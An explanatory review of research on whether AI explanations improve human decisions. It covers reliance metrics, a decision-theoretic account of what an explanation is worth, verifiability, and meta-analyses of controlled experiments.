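# Does the form of an AI explanation change how well people decide? Evidence from advice, concept-based models and explainable agents

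## What makes a decision taken with an explainable agent good?

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to make the output of AI systems understandable to their users. An explainable agent is an AI system that advises people, or acts over time, and gives them some explanation of what it does. The explanation may be a shaded patch on an X-ray, a set of similar past cases, a decision rule or a paragraph of text. Developers want such explanations for several reasons, including debugging and legal compliance. A central promise is that people who can see an AI's reasons should know when to follow it and when to overrule it, and so decide better.

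Whether explanations help people make better decisions depends partly on what "better" means. Researchers have measured the share of right answers, how often people accept the advice, how much they trust the system and how well they can predict what it will do. These measures can move in opposite directions within a single experiment.

### Advisers and teammates

In most experiments, the AI advises and a person makes the final decision. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), a person looks at a photograph of a plate of food and answers whether fat makes up at least a certain share of its nutrients, such as 30%. A simulated AI recommends yes or no. The decision is a single answer, and the experimenters know the correct one.

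In other experiments, the agent also acts. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) describes a person building a house in the video game Minecraft against the clock while an agent leaves extra materials in a chest. The person has to keep track of the agent's actions while building, without approving each one. A bad decision wastes time, for example when both collect wood and nobody collects stone. Researchers who study shared tasks therefore look at both the pair's performance and the person's situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next.

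The simplest aid to that awareness is a status explanation, a short message about what the agent is doing now. Participants in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) received such messages but also wanted a teammate that would notice their mistakes, propose corrections and negotiate who does what. The agent had no model of the human, so its status messages could not have done any of this, however accurate they were.

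### Policies that people can read, and explanations added afterwards

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, the agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The result is a policy, the rule that turns each observation into an action. The policy is written π(s) = a for a state s and an action a, or π(a|s) if the rule gives each action a probability. Similarly, an adviser that classifies photographs turns each photograph into an answer, but in one step.

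An interpretable policy has a form that people can follow directly. For the Minecraft helper, it might be a small decision tree that says to fetch wood if the chest holds fewer than ten planks and stone otherwise. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) lists 54 works that train an interpretable policy from the start, in forms such as trees, rules, equations and short programs. A concept-based policy is partly interpretable. A model predicts named properties of the situation and then chooses its action from those properties alone, so a user can correct a wrong property, as *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

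More often the agent is a large neural network that nobody can follow, and a separate method explains its behaviour after training. *TREX* (2026) distinguishes interpretable from post-hoc explanation in this way. One post-hoc method trains a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network. A surrogate used alongside the network is a post-hoc explanation, but one that replaces the network is an interpretable policy, though possibly a less capable one.

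The distinction matters for decisions because a post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the model. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that a correct prediction can come with a wrong explanation, and a wrong prediction with a plausible one. Someone who judges the advice by its explanation will then reject some correct advice and accept some that is wrong.

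### The forms an explanation can take

Explanation structure, or form, means what an explanation is made of, how detailed it is, and how and when people see it. For example, if an AI says that a slice of cake with nuts and cream-cheese frosting is at least 30% fat, it could give any of the following explanations for that answer.

| Form | What the person might see beside the answer |
|---|---|
| Highlighted features (feature attribution) | The photograph, with shading on the frosting and nuts as the areas that weighed most |
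| Similar examples | Photographs of four other desserts that the AI groups with this one, all with at least 30% fat |
| Counterfactual | A change that would have reversed the answer: "without the frosting, no" |
| Rule or decision tree | "If the plate holds cheese or fried food, answer yes" |
| Concepts | "Dairy: present. Nuts: present. Deep-fried: no", with the answer computed from this list |
| Free text | "The frosting and the nuts are both rich in fat, and together they make up much of the slice" |

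Each form of explanation leaves the person something different to work out. Shading marks part of the picture, and the viewer has to guess why that part matters. With similar examples, the viewer has to work out what they have in common, but some errors are easy to spot. In one item designed by Buçinca and colleagues, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the example photographs revealed the mistake. Their other form of explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, which is close to the concept row of the table. One participant complained that such a list shows what the AI detects but not why it reaches its conclusion.

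### Counting good decisions

In the adviser setting, the natural measure is accuracy, the number of right decisions divided by the total number of decisions. Suppose a person and an AI separately judge the same 100 plates. Both are right on 58, only the AI is right on 22, only the person is right on 12, and neither is right on 8. The person's accuracy is 70% and the AI's is 80%. Someone who sided with whichever was right each time the two differed would reach 92%.

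Now the person sees the AI's answers, with explanations, and makes the final decisions. The middle column below shows the result with one explanation, and the last column shows the result with a more persuasive one.

| | Plates | Right with explanation A | Right with persuasive explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Only the AI right | 22 | 18 | 22 |
| Only the person right | 12 | 6 | 1 |
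| Neither right | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total right** | 100 | **82** | **81** |
| **Final answer matches the AI's** | 100 | **90** | **99** |

(With a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are the same answer, so the 8 plates that defeat both count as agreement.)

Explanation B raises agreement with the AI by nine plates but lowers accuracy by one. Underreliance, the rejection of right advice, falls from four plates to none, while overreliance, the acceptance of wrong advice by someone who had the right answer, rises from six plates to eleven. A designer who tracked only the acceptance rate would count B as a success. Both teams achieve complementary performance, meaning that they beat the better of the two parties working alone, by one or two plates. Each team still gets ten or eleven plates wrong that one of the two parties had right.

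How often people agree with an AI is, in general, a poor guide to how well they decide. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, split final accuracy into right advice that the person accepts and wrong advice that the person overrides. Suppose an AI is right on 7 of 10 cases and a person accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations. The person scores 100% if those seven are the right ones, but only 40% if all three overrides fall on right recommendations. Different acceptance rates can also produce the same accuracy. In a hypothetical case from Schoeffer and colleagues, people start by accepting half the advice and getting half their answers right. One explanation cuts acceptance to 30% and another raises it to 90%, yet both lift accuracy to 60%.

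*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes two ratios that separate the two kinds of error. Relative AI reliance is calculated from the cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, and is the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer. This is 82% (18 of 22) with explanation A and 100% with B. Relative self-reliance is calculated from the cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, and is the share in which the person keeps their answer. This is 50% with A and 8% with B. Both ratios leave out the plates on which the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) observes that nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI in those cases.

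An older method counts overreliance across all the AI's errors. With explanation A, the person ends up with the AI's wrong answer on 14 of 20 plates, or 70%. The newer, narrower count gives 6 of 12, or 50%. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used the older count and ten that used the newer one, so two published rates of overreliance may not measure the same thing.

Neither convention separates following the AI too often from following it on the wrong occasions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, do this by asking what an ideal decision-maker would score who followed the AI exactly as often as the real one. With explanation A the person follows the AI on 24 of the 34 plates where the two differ. An ideal chooser who did the same would side with the AI on all 22 plates where it alone is right and on two where it is wrong, for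 a total of 90. Of the ten points lost against a perfect 92, then, two come from following too often and eight from poor discrimination between good and bad advice. With explanation B the person follows the AI on 33 of 34, and no one could do better than 81 at that rate. All eleven lost points come from excessive following. The remedies would differ too: B's users need a reason to hold back, and A's users need help in telling the cases apart. (The figure of 92 assumes that the photographs contain enough information to settle every disagreement. Guo and colleagues use the best score that the available information permits, which can be lower.)

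The older count needs only the AI's advice and the person's final answer. The two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues and the split of lost points from Guo and colleagues also need the answer the person would have given alone. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions have no such first step, and that people may cling to an answer once they have given it. Asking for a first answer may therefore change the behaviour being measured.

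Accuracy also has a weakness, because it treats all mistakes as equal, so a missed tumour counts the same as an unnecessary biopsy. Guo and colleagues instead score decisions by their payoff, which is equivalent to accuracy when all errors lower the payoff by the same amount.

### Trust, satisfaction and prediction as substitutes

Many evaluations ask people what they think of the explanations. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), for example, measured decision support through agreement with statements such as "The explanation helped me make a better decision," but people may be mistaken about whether an explanation improved their decision.

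Another problem with trust is that it is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still concludes that this particular advice is the best option. Another customer trusts the adviser but rejects one recommendation. Time pressure, perceived risk and confidence in one's own judgement all affect whether trust leads to reliance. Even if more trust did lead to more reliance, it would help only where the advice was right.

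People's satisfaction with an explanation can also fail to match what they do with it. Participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) welcomed explanations and looked more at the part of the screen that held them, but the explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted, and participants felt no more confident in their decisions. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave an agent feedback and then saw how its behaviour had changed. Overall satisfaction was about the same for three ways of choosing what to show. People who saw the board they had commented on agreed most strongly that the explanation revealed the effect of their feedback, but the best final agents came from another group, whose display stressed salient contrasts.

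Asking people to predict the AI's decisions looks more rigorous, since each answer is right or wrong. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether results from such proxy tasks carry over to real decisions. In their first experiment, 183 people saw 24 plates of food with the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. The AI was right on 75% of plates. Each person saw similar examples as the explanation for half the plates and ingredient lists for the other half. They predicted the AI's decision correctly on 64% of plates with either type of explanation. They trusted the AI slightly more when it gave examples (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale) and found it less demanding to understand, and 62% preferred it.

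In the second experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. This time 63% preferred the AI with ingredient lists, reversing the preference in the first experiment, and 65% trusted it more. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two forms, either overall or on plates where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, people reached the right answer 63% of the time with examples and 48% with ingredient lists. Most people therefore preferred and trusted the form that helped them less when the AI was wrong, a difference that had not shown up in the prediction task. A near-identical repeat of both experiments produced the same main results.

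Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort is the reason. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's output from it, but a person judging a plate of food can skip the explanation and take the recommendation. Their third study fits this account, though it had only 11 participants. The participants thought aloud while making real decisions, and eight of them preferred the examples, as people had on the prediction task. Thinking aloud had probably made them read the explanations more closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) also reports that participants often did not consider explanations in detail, especially when the AI's suggestion matched what they already thought.

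### What to compare with what

A score for people with an explained AI means little without a comparison. In the food experiment, people were right on 46% of plates with no AI, 68% with unexplained recommendations, and 74% with explained recommendations. The AI alone was right on 75%. People with explained recommendations therefore did much better than people with no AI (28 points), modestly better than people with unexplained recommendations (6 points, with only 19 people in the unexplained group), and slightly worse than the AI alone.

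Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, name two of these comparisons. Augmentation means the combination beats the person alone, and synergy means it beats both the person alone and the AI alone. They cite an experiment that ran the same design on several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, which is augmentation without synergy. On photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, which is synergy. Without the AI-alone figures, both results would look like successes, and the hotel reviews would look like the greater one, with a gain of 14 points over people alone compared with 9 for the birds.

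None of this isolates the effect of the explanation. To do that, a study needs a comparison group that receives the same advice without reasons. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the causal effect that providing it has on people's decisions. Randomly assigning people to receive advice with or without reasons is the direct way to estimate that effect.

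In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) divided 300 people into three groups, which received no AI help, AI predictions alone, or AI predictions explained by a short rule. Half of each group judged from census data whether someone had a high income, and half judged whether a defendant would reoffend. On the census task, both AI groups were clearly more accurate than the group with no AI, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Without the predictions-only group, the improvement could easily have been credited to the explanations. On the reoffending task, neither kind of help made a significant difference. Of the 200 people who saw predictions, 14 were more accurate than the AI on their own set of cases, and ten of those 14 had seen no explanation.

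## Can an explanation improve a decision in theory?

When explained advice works no better than unexplained advice, as on the census task of Alufaisan and colleagues, the explanations may have been poor, or the task may have left nothing for any explanation to add. Guo, Ustun and Hullman distinguish these possibilities using statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. They calculate the most anyone could gain from the information in a task and compare it with what people gained.

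### The parts of a decision

Their framework describes a decision with four terms. The state *s* is the fact the decision-maker does not know, such as whether a patient has a disease. The action *a* is the choice, such as whether to order a biopsy. The utility *u(a, s)* is the score for taking that action in that state. The signal *v* is everything the decision-maker can see before choosing: the features of the case (*x*), the AI's prediction (*ŷ*) and the explanation (*z*).

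In one version of the biopsy example, a biopsy scores 0 if the patient is ill and −100 if the patient is healthy, while doing nothing scores −10 either way. If the probability of disease is *p*, a biopsy scores −100(1 − *p*) on average, so it is the better choice only when *p* is above 90%. An explanation that raises a doctor's estimate from 50% to 80% has no value for this decision, because the doctor should still not do the biopsy.

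To find the most that a signal could be worth, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often every combination of signal and state occurs. This reasoner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Its average score with signal *V* is

R(V) = E_v [ max_a E[ u(a, s) | v ] ]

The inner part is the best expected score after seeing one particular signal, and the outer part averages that score over all possible signals. Nobody who sees the same signal can beat R(V) on average. The baseline is R(∅) = max_a E[u(a, s)], the score of a reasoner who has no signal and so must choose the same action every time.

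### What an ideal reasoner gains

Proposition 1 of the paper concerns the most common kind of explanation, one that a fixed procedure computes from the input and the prediction. Highlighted features are an example. The proposition is that such an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the prediction:

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

Since *z* is a function of *x* and *ŷ*, anyone who knows the function and has *x* and *ŷ* can work out *z* before seeing it. Seeing *z* therefore does not change the probability of any state, so the best action and the expected score stay the same. Guo and colleagues derive this result from the statistician David Blackwell's 1953 theorem that processing a signal cannot make it more valuable for any decision. The prediction is also a function of the input, so the ideal reasoner does not need the prediction either.

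People are not ideal reasoners, and a toy example shows how much that matters. Suppose a decision involves two clues, each independently present or absent with equal probability, and the right answer is "yes" exactly when the clues differ. Someone who knows this rule is always right after reading both clues, but is right only half the time after reading just the first, because either answer is still equally likely. If an AI then displays "the clues differ" or "the clues match", the person who read one clue goes from 50% to 100% accuracy, while an ideal reasoner, who has already compared the clues, gains nothing.

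A correct "yes" or "no" recommendation would have helped a person just as much if they were willing to follow it. The message adds value only for someone who would not follow a recommendation alone or who has reason to doubt it.

Reading only one clue can be sensible. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) applies rational inattention, a model from economics, to AI advice. In this model, thinking takes effort, and people maximise their expected payoff minus that effort, which is measured by how much the thinking reduces uncertainty. If comparing the clues takes more effort than the extra right answers are worth, guessing is the rational choice. The paper's example is a person choosing one label for a picture from about a thousand. An AI that narrows the options to a short list does some of the thinking for them, so they can focus on the labels that remain.

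Hullman's *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* describes two ways an explanation can help someone who decides imperfectly. It can give information about the state directly, such as the probability that the prediction is right. It can also help indirectly, if people compare how the AI used the features with their own idea of how those features relate to the answer. Feature attributions can help only in the second way, so anyone who proposes them assumes that people make poor use of the information they already have.

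### Three measures of value

Guo and colleagues define three values, and the two-clue case, with one point for a right answer, gives a number for each.

| Value of the explanation | Formula | What it measures | Two-clue case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | R(x) − R(∅) | How much the details of each case are worth to an ideal reasoner | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Human-complementary | R(yᴴ, x) − R(yᴴ) | How much those details add to the judgements (yᴴ) that people already make alone | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
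| Behavioural | B − B₋z | How much better people score with the explanation (B) than with the same advice without it (B₋z) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

The explanation *z* does not appear in the first two formulas. By Proposition 1 it adds nothing to *x*, so it can only help a person extract what *x* already contains. The ceiling is therefore a property of the task, as Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*. Using a different explanation method does not change it. If the ceiling is barely above the baseline, an experiment on that task can show little about any explanation.

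Only the behavioural value needs an experiment with people. It can be negative, and it can also exceed the theoretical value. For example, if people misread the clues so badly that they scored 0.3 alone, less than the 0.5 they could get by always answering "yes", raising their score to 1 would be a gain of 0.7.

The house-price example in the 2025 version of the paper shows why the second value matters. Knowing the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the building material would reduce the average error of an ideal reasoner's price estimates by 24.2 percentage points. If the reasoner already had people's own estimates, the same three facts would reduce the error by only 9 points. People were already using much of that information, so an explanation that helped them use the rest would improve their estimates by far less than the first figure suggests.

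For the biopsy example, the 2026 revision uses chest X-rays from hospital records. Blood tests for heart problems determine whether each patient counts as ill, and a biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it does not. The information in the X-rays raises the ideal reasoner's score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score. That leaves meaningful room for an explanation to improve decisions, but no doctor saw one in this example. In place of doctors' decisions, the example uses the output of a set of rules applied to the radiologists' written reports.

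Such ceilings are estimates that depend on how the analyst groups the data. Every X-ray is unique, so a reasoner who treated each one as its own signal could look up the right diagnosis in the records and score perfectly. Guo and colleagues avoid this by sorting similar cases into clusters, chosen so that the reasoner does about as well on new cases as on old ones. Clustering discards detail, so people who see the original images could in principle beat a ceiling calculated from the clusters.

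The payoffs may also be uncertain, since a missed diagnosis can matter more in a young patient than in an old one. In such cases, the paper recommends calculating the theoretical value under a set of payoffs that differ in how sure one must be before acting, and reporting the lowest value.

### Two older experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues apply these measures to two published experiments. The first, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from a travel site, and paid online workers had written the fakes. A simple model that weighs individual words was right on 87% of the 320 test reviews. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, about as well as guessing, and people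 who saw the model's answer were right 61.9% of the time.

Some participants saw an explanation along with the model's answer. One group saw a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the most weight in the model. Another saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one. A third saw a random heatmap, which shaded ten words chosen at random. In the reanalysis, accuracy was 0.10 higher with heatmaps, 0.08 higher with examples and 0.07 higher with random heatmaps than with the model's answer alone.

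The random shading was unrelated to the review's honesty or the model's reasoning, yet it produced about 70% of the gain from the real heatmap. A likely reason is that it made people follow the model more often. Lai and Tan found that people accepted the model's answer on 73.4% of reviews with random heatmaps and 78.7% with real ones, both higher than without an explanation. Because the model was right far more often than the participants, almost anything that increased acceptance would also have increased accuracy.

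By a rough calculation, participants in both groups scored only a percentage point or two higher than they would have by following the model equally often at random. Someone who followed the model on a random 78.7% of reviews, and gave the opposite answer on the rest, would be right on 0.787 × 87% + 0.213 × 13%, or about 71%. The participants with real heatmaps scored 72.5%. For random heatmaps, the same calculation gives 67%, and participants scored about 69%.

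The calculation supports only the conclusion that real heatmaps were more persuasive. Lai and Tan go further and take the extra acceptance with real heatmaps as a sign that people got useful information from the word weights. But other details also increased acceptance. Participants who read that the model was only 50% accurate followed it more often than those who read nothing about its accuracy.

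An experiment that compares explained with unexplained advice can therefore show that an explanation raised accuracy without showing that its content was the reason. A placebo such as the random heatmap separates the effect of the content from the effect of showing any explanation. The distinction matters because persuading people to accept the AI's advice helps only while the AI is the better judge. By the same arithmetic, extra acceptance of a model that was right on fewer than half the reviews would have lowered accuracy.

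In the second experiment, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, and none of the explanations changed their accuracy much. People can usually do this without help, so they had less to gain from the AI's answer or its explanation.

### Does an explanation have to let people check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviewed a larger set of experiments and proposed that an explanation produces complementary performance only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. In its main example, an AI says that the exit of a maze is reachable and draws a path to it. A person can then follow the path to see whether it crosses a wall, instead of having to solve the maze or take the AI's word. Similarly, many hard problems in computer science can take exponentially long to solve, but their solutions are quick to check.

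Even a poor adviser can improve people's decisions if they can recognise every correct answer it gives. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts pictures into a thousand categories and is right on 10% of them. A person who gets 80% right without help would accept the AI's correct answers and sort the rest themselves, for an expected accuracy of 10% + 0.8 × 90%, or 82%.

Most explanations don't let a person check whether the AI's answer is right. An AI might label a film review as positive and highlight praise for the special effects, which looks convincing until the person reads the closing lines about how disappointing the film was. If the AI gives the right answer but highlights irrelevant words, a person who doesn't reject the answer outright still has to work it out from scratch. When the outcome depends partly on chance, as with reoffending, no explanation can show whether the prediction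 is right.

Fok and Weld's review lists 29 combinations of study and task. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and all five achieved complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people also achieved it with just the AI's recommendation and confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld were classifying studies whose results had already appeared, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a matter of judgement. A prediction made in advance is a stronger test, and they offer one. They expect that people choosing the nearest of three exits will be helped by seeing the shortest path to each, but not by seeing only a path to the recommended exit, because that cannot show that the other two are farther.

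On this account, it matters little for a single decision whether an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer. A path drawn by a separate program would help the person in the maze just as much. An accurate description of the AI's reasoning would not help if nobody could check it, as with the thousands of weights in a large linear model.

Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can improve a decision even if it doesn't let people verify the AI's answer. Someone whose knowledge covers some of the features in the explanation can use it to estimate how likely the AI is to be right, and weigh the recommendation accordingly.

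An example with invented numbers shows how an explanation can improve decisions even if the person verifies nothing. Suppose an AI is right on 70 of 100 cases and a person working alone is right on 60. The AI's reasons look sensible to the person in 56 of the 70 cases where it is right and in 12 of the 30 where it is wrong. The person accepts the advice when the reasons look sensible and otherwise decides alone. If they are right on 60% of the 32 cases they decide alone, they get 56 + 19, or about 75, right in total, which is more than either the AI or the person would get alone. But if the reasons look sensible in 60% of cases whether or not the AI is right, the person gets 42 right by accepting the advice and 24 by deciding alone. That total of 66 is lower than the AI's 70.

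Guo and colleagues are therefore right that verification is not logically necessary. Fok and Weld partly allow for this, since they treat verifiability as a matter of degree and accept that an explanation can help by making an answer easier to check. The remaining disagreement is a factual one about how often an AI's reasons look worse to people when its answer is wrong. In the experiments that Fok and Weld collected, this does not seem to have happened often enough for highlighted features to help.

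### What the person has to know already

Both sides of that dispute assume the person knows something about the task. In the two-clue case, the message "the clues differ" is useless to someone who doesn't know that differing clues mean "yes". Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove this point formally in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*.

A person might understand three things: the right answer for each case, the model's answer for each case, and the model's error, which is where the two differ. An explanation derived from the model alone can improve understanding of the model's answers. But once the person has seen the model's answer, the explanation cannot improve their understanding of the right answer or the model's error unless they have some intuition about the task. Without that intuition, a person can do no better than follow the model, so complementary performance is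 impossible. This theorem assumes that the model's answer is the best it can give, with no unused information for the explanation to reveal.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the AI highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the AI associates this string of symbols with the sports category, but not whether the AI is right to do so. A human reader can judge that because they know what basketball is.

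People can use intuition to judge whether a feature in an explanation is relevant and whether it should count for or against the prediction, but their intuition can be wrong. In the hotel data, the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake review, but most people would dismiss it as irrelevant. All the hotels were in Chicago, and people who had never stayed at one tended to name the city rather than a street or a neighbourhood. Someone who rejected the model's answer because it relied on "Chicago" would have ignored a good clue.

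To see how intuition affects reliance, Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to judge from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. An invented model supplied predictions and highlighted one of the two features as important. Of the participants, 106 saw the labels "feature A" and "feature B" instead of the real ones, so they could not tell what the numbers meant and had no basis for judging the advice. They agreed with the model on 70.64% of cases, compared with 54.32% for those who saw the real labels.

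A second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation by keeping the predictions the same. Among the 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both, agreement with the model was 90.71% when it highlighted education and 83.57% when it highlighted age. A reason that conflicted with their beliefs made them somewhat more sceptical of an answer they would probably have given themselves. The experiment shows that intuition changes what people accept, but it measured only agreement, so it does not show that intuition makes them more accurate.

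Designers can get around the theorem's limit by including information that does not come from the model. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting how often the model is right when it relies on a given feature, for example 90% of the time when "Chicago" is important. The example reviews in the hotel experiment arguably also provided outside information, because they came with their true labels, which are facts about the task rather than about the model.

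### Where the proposition does not apply

Proposition 1 assumes that the ideal reasoner sees everything the AI sees and knows how signals and states are related. Both assumptions suit an adviser that judges a photograph or text the person can also see, but they are less suited to an agent that acts alongside someone. The two consequences below are inferences from these assumptions, not results that Guo and colleagues report.

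If the person cannot see the agent's input, an explanation can give them new facts. Suppose that in the two-clue case only the agent sees the second clue. The message "the clues differ" now raises even an ideal reasoner's accuracy from 50% to 100%, because the first clue alone could not have revealed this. Even a status message that gives no reasons can be valuable, such as a robot's report to someone in another room that a corridor is blocked.

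The other gap is in knowledge of the partner's policy. The Minecraft helper fetches wood if the chest holds fewer than ten planks and stone otherwise, and a person working with it wants to fetch whichever the helper does not. The unknown state is now the helper's next action. The proposition's ideal reasoner already knows how the helper's choices depend on the chest, so learning the rule would add nothing. A new teammate can see eight planks in the chest without knowing what the helper will fetch. If they treat wood and stone as equally likely, they will duplicate the helper's work half the time. Reading the rule once would let them avoid this every time, provided they can see the chest and remember the rule.

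## Which forms of explanation have changed decisions in experiments?

Researchers have run enough experiments on AI advice to pool the results in meta-analyses, which combine many experiments into one estimate. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how people did alone, how the AI did alone and how the two did together. They found 74 papers describing 106 experiments. Many of the experiments tried several set-ups, so the papers gave 370 separate results. (Accounts of this work disagree about its size because some count each paper as a study and others count each experiment.)

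Meta-analysts compare results across different tasks by dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On this scale, people with an AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Neither figure depended significantly on whether the AI gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and more on other questions, such as how to divide a task between a person and an AI.

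Their test compares set-ups with explanations to set-ups without them, and these often come from different experiments with different tasks and different AIs. Those differences could easily hide the effect of an explanation that raised everyone's accuracy by a point or two.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, more directly compared people who received explained advice with people in the same experiment who received unexplained advice. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) The analysis covers 27 articles, with 7,706 participants in this comparison. Explanations raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), or about half a percentage point if individual scores in an experiment typically vary by five or six points. People with explained advice scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people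 with no AI, so most of the benefit came from the AI's answers.

Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is higher if, for example, researchers exclude some participants afterwards or do not describe how they assigned people to groups. Low-risk studies showed a gain of 0.05, which was not significant, while the few high-risk studies showed 0.28. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

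### What a small average can hide

Explanations could have a small average effect because they rarely matter, or because they help in some cases and do harm in others. An example with invented numbers shows how the second could happen within a single experiment. Suppose an explanation makes people more inclined to accept whatever the AI recommends. Their accuracy rises by 4 points on cases where the AI is right and falls by 21 points on cases where it is wrong. The overall effect depends on how often the AI is right:

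| The AI is right on | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of cases | 3.8 | 1.05 | +2.75 points |
| 84% of cases | 3.36 | 3.36 | 0 |
| 70% of cases | 2.8 | 6.3 | −3.5 points |

The explanation and the people are the same in all three rows, but an experimenter would report that the explanation helps if the AI were very accurate and harms if it were mediocre.

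In Haag's data, five of the 68 comparisons accounted for most of the disagreement between studies. Without them, the average was almost unchanged, at 0.10, and the results were fairly consistent. This looks more like a small effect in most settings, with a few large exceptions, than an even mixture of successes and failures.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that the relative skill of the person and the AI affected their combined performance much more than explanations did. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Anyone who wants to know whether an explanation helps people make that judgement should therefore consider how good the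 AI is compared with its users.

### An AI about as good as its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, listed eight earlier experiments in which explanations had seemed to improve people's decisions. In all eight, the AI would have done better without the person, so an explanation could improve decisions just by making people follow the AI more often. To test whether explanations could do more than that, Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person.

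The experiment had 1,626 participants and three tasks. One group judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, and another judged 50 book reviews. The AI was right on 84% of each set. A third group answered 20 four-option logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools. The AI was right on 65% of these. Participants learned the right answer after every case and earned a bonus for accuracy. In the review tasks, anyone who simply copied the AI could not earn the full bonus.

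For each task, about 100 people worked alone and about 100 saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score. Other groups of about the same size saw the recommendation, the score and one of these explanations:

- **Reasons for the recommended answer.** In the review tasks, the AI highlighted the words that weighed most towards its answer. In the logic task, participants read a short argument, which the researchers had adapted from a test-preparation book or written themselves.
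- **Reasons for the top two answers.** Participants also saw the case for the AI's second choice, in a different colour.
- **Adaptive explanations.** Participants saw reasons for both answers when the AI's confidence was low, and for only the recommended answer when it was high.

For the review tasks, another group saw adaptive explanations in which one of the researchers, rather than a program, chose the phrases to highlight.

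All the groups with an AI achieved complementary performance. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% with the recommendation and confidence score, while the AI alone scored 84%. Participants who were shown highlighted reasons for the recommended answer did no better, scoring 88%. None of the explanations significantly improved on the confidence score in any of the three tasks. The hand-picked phrases did no better than the program's, so poor highlighting does not seem to explain the lack of improvement.

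On beer reviews and logic questions, giving people reasons for the AI's recommended answer made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations persuaded people to follow the advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad, which accounts for the lack of overall change.

Book reviews were the exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people did about 5% better with highlighted reasons than with the confidence score alone. Most of the AI's mistakes in this task were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that feedback helped participants notice these obvious errors and learn to rely on the AI less. Among the participants whose comments they analysed, 30% in the book-review task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% in the logic task.

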